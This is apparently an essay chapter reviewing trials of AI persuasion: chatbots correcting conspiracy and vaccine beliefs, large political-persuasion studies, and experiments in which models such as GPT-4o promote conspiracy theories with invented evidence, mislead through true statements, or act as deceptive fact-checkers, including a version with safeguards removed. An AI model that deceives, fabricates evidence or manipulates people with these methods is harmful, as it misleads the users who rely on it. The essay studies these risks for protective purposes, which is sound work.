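An American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, found a chatbot more effective than an official brochure. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents spent much longer with the chatbot. The advantage disappeared when the minimum time was the same.

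My best guess is that written text did so well here, and so badly in the trials on antisemitism and the shootings, because it fitted people's reasons for their beliefs better here.

Parents who hesitate over the HPV vaccine tend to share a few worries, especially about side effects, and a good leaflet answers most of them. But a list of facts about a shooting may not address what made a particular person suspicious. If that is right, a personal dialogue adds most when people's reasons differ widely, as they did for the antisemitic theories.

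The largest success outside the West is Hou et al.'s trial in Shanghai and Anhui Province. They gave the parents of girls in 90 middle-school classes a chatbot to use for two weeks, while parents in another 90 classes received usual care. In the chatbot classes, 7.1 percent of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent in the others. The trial measured behavior rather than ratings on a scale, in a country where most families pay for the vaccine themselves. But usual care is a weak comparison, and a good leaflet and a reminder over the same two weeks might also have helped.

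An older trial, run in early 2022 before ChatGPT was released, had more troubling results. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* covers 2,045 people in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore who were responsible for children or older relatives who were unvaccinated or overdue for a dose. In the Thai group, chatbot users were less likely than non-users to lose confidence that the vaccine worked. But among those deciding for children in Hong Kong, 26 percent of users became less willing to accept vaccination, against 12 percent of non-users. In Singapore, 29 percent of users lost confidence in the vaccine's safety, against 10 percent of non-users. These figures are a poor guide to how today's models would perform, because today's models are far better at conversation, but they do show that a chatbot meant to encourage vaccination can discourage it.

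### Correcting a belief and improving judgment

Most of these trials measured only the belief that the AI had just argued against, so they could not show whether people became more discerning in general.

Studies that measured effects on topics beyond those covered had mixed results. Stagnaro and colleagues' lessons raised trust in the coming 2024 election, which they never mentioned, by 8.5 points. Sehgal and colleagues found no change in parents' intentions about flu or COVID-19 vaccines. In the breaking-news trials, people who had discussed the first Trump shooting were less suspicious about a second attempt two months later, but discussing the Kirk killing had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

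Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, showed participants news headlines paired with pictures, half of them real and half AI-generated, and asked which were which. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again, then judged new items without help. The chatbot could search the web, and its instructions were to persuade people of the right answer. Of 105 people recruited, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

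With the AI's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When people started out wrong, they switched in 81 percent of conversations. But when they judged new items right after the AI's help, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in week zero. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items, while people recognized real news about as well as before.

The researchers describe this as AI undermining independent judgment, but their data don't establish that. Every participant used the AI, so the study can't show how people would have done over the same month without it. They may have grown tired or bored by the end of a third 40-minute session. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the interval ran from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, which is compatible with no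 change. The researchers had also removed the six items that their system got wrong, so the AI was unusually reliable and participants had good reason to rely on it.

The safer conclusion is that three sessions of correction did not make people noticeably more accurate without the AI's help. Average unaided accuracy did not improve, yet Rani and colleagues classified 18 of the 67 participants as people who began sceptical of the AI and came to credit it with teaching them.

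Parents in Hou et al.'s trial got better at recognizing rumors after using a chatbot about one vaccine for two weeks. What they learned may not help them recognize a rumor about something else, such as a bank.

For people who meet new falsehoods every day, whether a correction helps them question other claims matters more than its size. An assistant can tell the man with the annuity about the withdrawal charge and save him from this contract, but next month a different chatbot may offer him another product and leave out something else. Unless he has learned to ask what it would cost to get out, he will need the assistant again, and he will be unprotected whenever it is switched off, mistaken or serving someone else's interests.

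How an assistant helps may affect how much its user learns. In Rani and colleagues' recordings, the AI's use of guiding questions correlated with better unaided detection of fakes afterwards (0.29), and with slightly worse accuracy while the AI was still there. They checked 21 conversational habits and did not assign any of them at random, so this could easily be chance. A randomised trial would be worthwhile, because an assistant that asks the man what he would pay to leave in year three may teach him more than one that tells him not to sign.

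## Experiments that change one part of the dialogue

The effects of guiding questions are hard to isolate, and so are those of other parts of a dialogue. A correction dialogue gives a believer counter-evidence, several minutes of polite attention, a machine to talk to and a fair idea of what the researchers hope to see. Comparing it with a chat about cats and dogs shows the combined effect of these parts, but not which part is responsible.

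To find out, researchers write several versions of the dialogue that differ in one respect and assign people to them at random, so that any difference in the results, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the part that differs:

contribution of an ingredient = fall in belief with it − fall in belief without it

Suppose belief falls by 12 points in the full dialogue. If it also falls by 12 points in a version without compliments, the compliments add nothing. If it doesn't fall at all in a version without evidence, the dialogue needs evidence. Evidence still might not be enough by itself, so a good experiment also includes a version that removes most of the other ingredients. Researchers make these versions by changing the language model's instructions, but a model told to leave out evidence may also become vaguer or more evasive.

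### Taking out the evidence

An early version of *Just the Facts*, which Costello and colleagues circulated in 2025, describes an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, all with GPT-4. In one version, the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds. In another, they asked people to debate the AI and try to convince it that the conspiracy theory was true. In others, the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, or kept its explanations short. Belief fell in every version except when the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counter-evidence.

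The last result also makes it less likely that people in the earlier trials lowered their ratings just to please the researchers. Someone whose AI partner argues against their theory without evidence can guess what the researchers want as easily as someone who gets the full dialogue. If guessing were enough, belief should have fallen in both groups.

With about 160 people per version, the experiment could detect the effect disappearing completely, but it could easily have missed differences of a few points between the other versions. So disclosing the AI's aim may have weakened the effect slightly.

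Costello and colleagues also found that only the AI's reasoning-based tactics were reliably associated with larger changes in belief. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. Both findings are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, and most people would rather say that evidence convinced them than that flattery did.

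The effect was larger among people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own views. That fits an objection from Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, in *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* (Nautilus, 2025). Some beliefs tie people to a family, a church or a political group, and Oktar doubts that information alone will do much to change such a belief when giving it up could damage those ties. *Just the Facts* has more evidence on what persuades the people who change their minds than on why others don't.

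### The same arguments under a human label

One popular explanation for the 2024 result was that people will accept arguments from a machine that they would resist from a person. Annie Duke, a cognitive psychologist and former poker champion, suggested in *The Washington Post* that arguing with an AI did not put people's identity at stake the way arguing with a person does.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". All of them talked to GPT-4o for two rounds. The researchers also varied whether it wrote in a human-like style. Of the 955 people in the final sample, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and 449 discussed some other belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

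Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. The study had no control conversation, so some of that fall might have happened anyway, but this does not affect the comparison between labels.

The word "expert" could also describe an AI, and not everyone in the expert group took it to mean a person. In their final comments, 45 percent of the group clearly wrote as if their partner had been human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

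Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different answer with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. They recruited British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and analysed data from 554 of them. Some participants knew they were debating an AI. Others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added typing delays, spelling mistakes and office hours to make this believable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the messages in both groups, following the same instructions.

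Compared with a chat about the fire department, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.9 points when the chat partner was labeled an AI and by 13.8 points when it was labeled a human. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, the opposite of what Duke's explanation would predict.

The gap between the labels is probably smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group, but made no equivalent cut to the AI-label group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had changed their beliefs as much as the AI-label group did, including them would shrink the gap from about 6 points to 4. If they had not changed their beliefs at all, it would shrink to less than 2. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the more gullible participants,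 but they could check only age, gender, education and initial belief.

The two experiments make it unlikely that the dialogues work because the persuader is an AI. If the AI label has any effect, it makes the dialogues less persuasive, which would give a hostile AI a reason to pose as a person.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot is less persuasive when people see it as politically biased. The stronger of two treatments lowered participants' ratings of how persuasive the chatbot had been by 0.31 standard deviations. It also made them somewhat less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (0.20) and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general (0.10). So telling people that an AI is meant to change their minds seems to make it only a little less persuasive, while giving them a reason to think it biased has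 a larger effect but also somewhat lowers their trust in honest chatbots.

### Two large studies of political persuasion

Two studies published in December 2025 tested persuasion on a much larger scale. They mostly concerned opinions about policies and candidates, so there was usually no false belief to correct, and the AI argued for whichever side the researchers assigned it. They are therefore weaker evidence about correcting false beliefs, but better evidence about what a persuader with its own agenda could do.

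*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A computer varied several parts of the conversation independently, including which model people talked to, whether it had extra training in persuasion, whether it had information about the participant, and which of eight strategies it followed. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each part, averaged over the others.

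The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's position. The next table shows how much particular changes raised or lowered that figure, and how they affected the share of the AI's factual claims that were accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Up with size, but only among models with the same later training |
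| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade best (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not clearly above zero | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to argue from facts | +2.3 | −16 for GPT-4o (March 2025), −10 and −14 for GPT-4.5 |
| Giving the model personal information | +0.4 | No figure |
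| Telling a model that argues from facts to make them up (Llama 405B) | −0.7, not clearly below zero | −2.5 |

**Model size.** Larger models were more persuasive, but later training could matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among the commercial models alone, size had no clear effect. These were the leading models of May 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since, so the prediction is a rough guide at best.

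The most successful method of training chatbots to persuade used a second model, a reward model, which had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the opinion shift produced by a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

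Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and get around the safeguards on commercial models. That may well be right, but their setup doesn't quite show it. The reward model that selected what the small model said was a version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model, and was trained through OpenAI's service. Someone building a hostile persuader at home would need an open model to replace it.

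**Personal information.** The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the argument, some of which used details such as age, education, ideology and party. On average, tailoring added only 0.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

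Correction dialogues may still work because they address a person's own reasons, even though knowing about someone in advance added so little in the British study. A model without a personal file can still read and answer what the person types. Conspiracy believers also tend to have more unusual reasons than people with an opinion on, say, a tax. A hostile persuader could still use personal data to impersonate someone's bank or choose when to approach them, and these experiments did not test that.

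The evidence on conversation itself is less consistent. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. In the much larger British study, a conversation beat a 200-word message by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5.

**Facts.** The most persuasive of the eight strategies was to present as many facts and as much evidence as possible. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think did less well. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the model told only to be persuasive, although both have a good reputation among campaigners.

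To see why, Hackenburg and colleagues measured *claim density*, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when it had to argue from facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions they tested, and 75 percent among commercial models.

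Claim density is therefore a good predictor of persuasion, but the evidence that it causes persuasion is weaker than the evidence from *Just the Facts*. Nobody assigned the number of claims directly, and a model that argues from facts may also sound more confident or stick closer to the subject. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be anything from weak to nearly perfect.

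Giving someone many facts is also not enough if the facts don't address what that person thinks. In the trials after the shootings of Trump and Kirk, Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that a list of 15 checked facts had far less effect than a dialogue. Facts probably persuade best when they answer what the person has just said. A language model can produce such facts almost instantly, and Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that this could let AI persuade better than even elite humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later tested this idea against champion debaters.

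### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search check all 466,769 claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 percent of the claims accurate. But most changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

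The researchers also examined the conversations with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. The AI made about 22 claims in each, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with between five and six claims in an average conversation, 16 percent of them inaccurate. So the most persuasive conversations contained roughly seven false or misleading claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

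That leaves open whether the errors helped persuade people or only accompanied the extra claims. David Rand, who co-wrote both December studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than truth. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain also stressed that neither paper claims inaccurate information is more persuasive.

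The British data somewhat support Rand's view. With the number of claims held constant, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, and telling Llama 405B to make up its facts did not make it more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it is a weak test of what a determined liar could do. Training on earlier persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so a trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable, though it may be common.

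For the other December study, *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. According to the abstract in Rand's *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science* (2025), the conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, also found large effects.

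In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, talking to a pro-Harris AI for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Pro-Trump chatbots also moved Harris voters towards him. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so this is further evidence that disclosure is a weak defence. However, people who volunteer for such a study may be more willing to listen than most voters.

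Here too the models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence, not psychological techniques. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025) single this out as a concern in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, their commentary on the two studies. In remarks quoted by Nature Asia, they suggest that the imbalance comes from the models' knowledge, and note that it appeared despite explicit instructions to be truthful. A guardian assistant built on a similar model might have the same gaps in its knowledge, and could miss the errors a hostile persuader makes.

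### What a hostile persuader could copy

If these conversations work mainly by supplying relevant claims, the correction trials are less reassuring than they appear. An AI talks someone out of a conspiracy theory by finding facts that bear on what the person just said and fitting them into an argument. A hostile AI can do the same without personal information about its target, and probably without disguising itself.

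The annuity chatbot, for instance, could easily add twenty more true statements about inflation, life expectancy and the stock market. The man can't check them all in a short conversation. A guardian assistant could check them, but it would find nothing wrong. The assistant could also warn him that the chatbot is designed to sell annuities, but he probably knows that, and similar disclosures did not protect people in these experiments. Still, most of those people were talking to an AI that was largely right, and they had no particular reason to suspect it of cheating them.

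The natural reply is that true claims are easier to support. Someone arguing for the truth can draw on plenty of consistent evidence that holds up under follow-up questions, while someone arguing for a falsehood has to omit, exaggerate or invent facts, which a critic can then point out. If so, an arguer should be more persuasive when their claim is true, and a guardian assistant would have this *truth advantage* most of the time.

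The reply is plausible, but it depends on someone checking the evidence. In the British study, the most persuasive conversations contained about seven inaccurate claims each, and people's views shifted anyway. Evidence for a falsehood may be harder to find, but that matters little if listeners accept invented evidence just as readily. Experiments on political opinions can't settle the question either, because there are facts on both sides of most policies.

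A direct test would use claims with known answers and have the same model, under the same instructions, argue for the true side with some people and the false side with others. The truth advantage is the difference between the two effects. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports a test of this kind. It also reports that a change in the design sharply reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories.

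Researchers could also fix the number of claims at, for example, 20 and vary how many are false. This would separate the effect of claim density from that of accuracy far better than telling a model to make things up, since the model may not comply. They could give half the participants ten minutes with a search engine to see whether the truth advantage grows when people can check the claims.

The most useful test for a guardian assistant would restrict the persuading AI to true statements, whichever side it argues for. If the AI then lost most of its power to convince people of falsehoods, a guardian that caught false statements could remove much of the danger. If it kept most of that power, a hostile AI could mislead people using only true statements (paltering), and the guardian would need to find what had been left out, such as the withdrawal charge on the man's annuity.

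## Trials in which the AI argues for truth or for falsehood

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, first released in January 2026, came close to running both of these tests. In three experiments with 2,724 Americans, GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others. In one experiment, it was instructed to use only accurate arguments. The revised version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), adjusted some of the estimates and added a fourth experiment with newer models, bringing the total to 3,996 people.

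### Why the researchers chose people who were unsure

It would be unfair to compare how far an AI can talk believers out of a theory with how far it can talk sceptics into one. Believers and sceptics differ in personality and in many other ways, and someone who starts at 90 on the 100-point belief scale can fall 90 points but rise only 10.

The researchers therefore asked participants to name a theory they were unsure about and explain why they partly believed and partly doubted it. An AI condensed this into one sentence, and only people who rated the sentence between 25 and 75 continued to the conversation. In the first experiment, the average starting rating was 55. A computer then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

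A fact-checking AI with web access rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true, so an AI arguing for a theory was almost always arguing for a falsehood.

The model received the same instructions whichever side it argued, apart from the side itself. It was to build the most compelling case it could, argue like a confident expert and keep going if the participant changed the subject. In every experiment except the third, it was also allowed to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that what they read might be inaccurate. A typical conversation with GPT-4o took between five and six minutes.

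There was no control conversation, which makes it harder to compare the sizes of the two effects. If everyone's rating would have fallen by one point anyway, the AI arguing for the theory raised ratings by one point more than it appeared to, and the AI arguing against it lowered them by one point less. The drift was probably small, because people didn't need a high starting rating to take part, but a difference of a point or two between the effects means little.

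### Results when the AI could lie

| Experiment | People | AI argued for the theory (points) | AI argued against it (points) | Truth advantage (points) | False claims, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | Up 13.6 | Down 12.1 | −1.5 | 26.5% and 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | Up 11.9 | Down 12.9 | +1.0 | 22.8% and 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 818 | Up 4.6 | Down 11.0 | +6.4 | 5.9% and 4.0% |

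When the model could lie, the truth advantage was too small to distinguish from zero, with confidence intervals of −4.0 to 1.0 points for the version without safeguards and −1.7 to 3.6 points for the standard version. There may have been a small advantage, but it clearly wasn't enough to protect people.

One participant suspected that the government was using aircraft to spread chemicals, known as "chemtrails", to control people's behavior, and rated the theory 49. Standard GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence for it. By the end, the participant wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power, and rated the theory 99.

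OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it had been told to, and so did the version without safeguards.

Very large shifts were more common toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. They may be right, but the scale probably explains part of the difference. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. Since the average starting point was 55, more people probably had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise.

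People also liked the misleading AI better. In the first experiment they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), said it gave them more new information (6.2 versus 5.1 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. They did not think it was more biased. One likely reason is that they already half believed the theory, so the AI was agreeing with them.

Trust in AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation and by 0.37 after the honest one. The difference is small, and the corresponding one in the second experiment could be chance. According to one sentence in the revised paper, the AI that argued *against* the theories got better ratings across all four experiments combined. This contradicts the paper's abstract, so the finding is most reliable for the two experiments with separately reported results. Even so, a user's good impression is no sign that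 a conversation was honest. The man with the savings might well think the annuity chatbot had been unusually helpful.

### How far true statements can mislead

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the standard model to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The model became almost two thirds less effective at promoting the theories, while its effectiveness at arguing against them hardly changed.

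An instruction this simple could be very useful, but the headline figure makes it look more protective than it is. In 14.8 percent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. Often it began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief *fell* by 14.4 points. In the other 85.2 percent, the model did as it was told and kept 64 percent of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. Putting the two together roughly reproduces the overall result:

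0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

So a little under half of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue its assigned side. A hostile persuader would not switch sides, so 7.6 points is a better guide than 4.6 to what it could achieve with mostly true statements. The researchers also compared the two sides using only conversations in which the model was willing to promote the theory, or would have been if asked. In those conversations, truth had an advantage of 3.1 points, and the interval barely excludes zero (0.1 to 6.1).

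The figure of 7.6 could be too high, because the conversations in which the model gave up were probably about the theories that are hardest to defend honestly, and because about 6 percent of its claims were still false. It could also be too low, because the model was instructed to use sound logic as well as accurate facts and may therefore have added caveats that a hostile persuader would leave out.

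The first two experiments also suggest that lies did not cause most of the increase in belief. In the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as in the average conversation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments did not assign accuracy at random and some theories have more true facts in their favor.

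The January abstract described all three experiments as preregistered, but according to the revision, the third was not. This is a minor weakness, because the third experiment repeated the second's preregistered design with only the instructions changed, which left the researchers little room to pick a convenient analysis.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that the restricted model was paltering. It could still stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true statements side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for truthful but misleading AI communication, draws on older psychological research that adds several more techniques: describing the same quantity differently, changing the order of the arguments, and giving a number more or less precisely. The annuity chatbot could use the first of these to turn a 7 percent withdrawal charge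 into a promise that the man would keep 93 percent of his money.

To catch any of this, a guardian assistant would have to judge whether a set of true statements gives a false impression, and people disagree about that. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in quiz experiments that persuaders used misleading statements less often than false ones. It also found that human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

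The guardian has an easier approach for familiar kinds of decisions, such as buying an annuity. It can check whether the chatbot left out anything a buyer needs to know, including fees, withdrawal charges and protection against inflation, without having to decide whether anyone meant to deceive. But no such checklist exists for a rumor about a colleague or for most conspiracy theories.

### Whom an accuracy instruction restrains

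Before the conversation began, the researchers gave the model the accuracy instruction in a few lines of text. In ordinary use, whoever runs the chatbot writes such instructions. An honest insurer or the developer of a guardian assistant could add this one and would probably lose little, because the restricted model was still about as good at arguing against false theories.

A fraudster would leave the instruction out. If a model's built-in safeguards blocked the deception, the fraudster could try to remove them with further training, as FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, did for the first experiment. An AI with its own goals might ignore the instruction whenever deception served those goals better. The person at the other end can't see a chatbot's instructions, so its promise to be truthful is no more reliable than whoever runs it.

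Developers can also build the restraint into the model itself, which makes it harder for an ordinary customer to remove. The fourth experiment showed that this is possible. In it, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models then among the most advanced, all with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average.

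The other three models usually followed their instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1, xAI's Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. These effects are mostly larger than GPT-4o's, possibly because the models are more persuasive, but also possibly because the conversations lasted nearly twice as long and the models wrote at least twice as much.

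The models that made false claims most often were not the most persuasive. When promoting a theory, Gemini made false claims 89 percent of the time and Claude 41 percent, yet Claude raised belief in the theory more. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the false claims affected belief.

Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking may well have changed. A hostile persuader needs only one capable model that doesn't refuse, so GPT-5.2's refusals protect people only from persuaders who don't have access to such a model.

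Truth did have a clear advantage in what people said they would share publicly. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for it, the proportion rose by 8 to 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could only just be due to chance, and showed no clear change with Gemini.

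Perhaps people are more careful about repeating a doubtful claim than about believing it. If they behave the same way with real posts, a falsehood planted by an AI would spread more slowly from person to person. This caution would not protect the man with the savings, because the annuity chatbot can succeed even if he tells no one.

### Correcting people after deliberate deception

The researchers could not ethically leave people believing invented evidence, so everyone who had talked to the misleading AI first read a notice that it might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. After that conversation, they rated the theory a third time.

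In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had risen from 49 to 99 ended at 10.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues write that the correction more than undid the deception, which is true relative to where people started. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief in the first experiment and 12.9 points below it in the second. People who were misled and then corrected ended with belief about 6 points higher than that group in the first experiment and about 10 points higher in the second. Some of the deception's effect may have survived the correction. The corrector may also have had less effect because its job was to rebut particular claims rather than the whole theory.

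The correction had several advantages that a guardian assistant would mostly lack.

The biggest was probably the official notice. The researchers, who knew for certain what the AI had been told to do, told participants that the AI had probably misled them, so the third rating partly measures whether people understood the notice. A guardian can offer only its own judgment, and a correct warning may look just like a false alarm to the user.

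The corrector also received the complete conversation and the persuader's instructions, which specified which side to take and allowed the persuader to make things up. A guardian will almost never see the instructions, so it has to infer both from what the persuader writes. It can read the conversation if the user lets it, although that would not cover a phone call or a chat on someone else's device.

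A guardian could count most on speed. The corrector spoke within minutes of the deception. An assistant already reading the conversation could be even faster and warn the man before he signed, though no correction in these experiments had to do that.

The corrector also spoke after the persuader had left, so the persuader couldn't reply. A guardian usually can't arrange this. The annuity chatbot could reply that withdrawal charges are standard, that the assistant is being overcautious and that the offer ends on Friday. It might even mention the charge early and explain it away, so that the assistant's later warning seemed like nothing new. An assistant that could block messages would have more control, but many users would not want to give it that power.

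No group in the experiments received only the notice or only the conversation, so the results don't show how much each contributed. If most of the effect came from the notice, a guardian would do much worse than the corrector did.

Two results from the fourth experiment are more encouraging. First, when people who had heard the honest case against their theory then had a corrective conversation, the honest arguments kept their effect. If correction had only taught people to distrust whatever an AI had told them, those arguments should have lost their effect too. This is some evidence of discernment, though the corrector was again working from the persuader's instructions.

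Second, GPT-4o made all the corrections, and it reversed the effect even when a newer model had done the persuading. An AI that protects people may therefore not need to be as capable as the hostile AI, provided that it is told what happened and the hostile AI does not reply.

### When the fact-checker is the one misleading people

The corrector was honest in all of the studies above. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI that is supposed to help people judge the news deliberately misleads them.

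In one trial, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong, and participants learned of the deception only at the end. Some participants saw just the verdict, while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

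One false headline in the 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organization had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one described a national bus tour with a campaign title and a stop in Raleigh.

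A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases, most of the effect came from the verdict. People who have accepted an AI as a fact-checker may believe its verdicts without much persuasion, which would make a hacked or dishonest one especially dangerous.

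Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or more emotional. A simpler explanation is that people were often already right. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only 1 when the AI confirms it, but can move down by 3 when the AI denies it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues largely avoided this problem by recruiting people near the middle of the scale, so their result is the better guide to whether falsehood is more persuasive than truth. They found no clear advantage for either side when the AI could lie.

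The preprint also covered a second group, who judged trivia instead of news, and at least one of its sample items was mislabeled. The preprint labeled "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is painted bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The published paper analyzes only the headlines, so this mistake does not affect its main results, but it shows that even careful researchers can easily mislabel a claim that a guardian would have to check in seconds.

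People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking showed no clear resistance to such explanations.

Deceptive explanations of false headlines were somewhat less convincing when the stated reason, even if true, would not have established that the headline was true. MIT Media Lab's summary for general readers, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), recommends teaching people to notice such gaps. That would catch careless deception, but not an invented fact that would prove the point if it were true. To catch that, users have to check the fact somewhere other than the assistant.

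## Contests between AI and human persuaders

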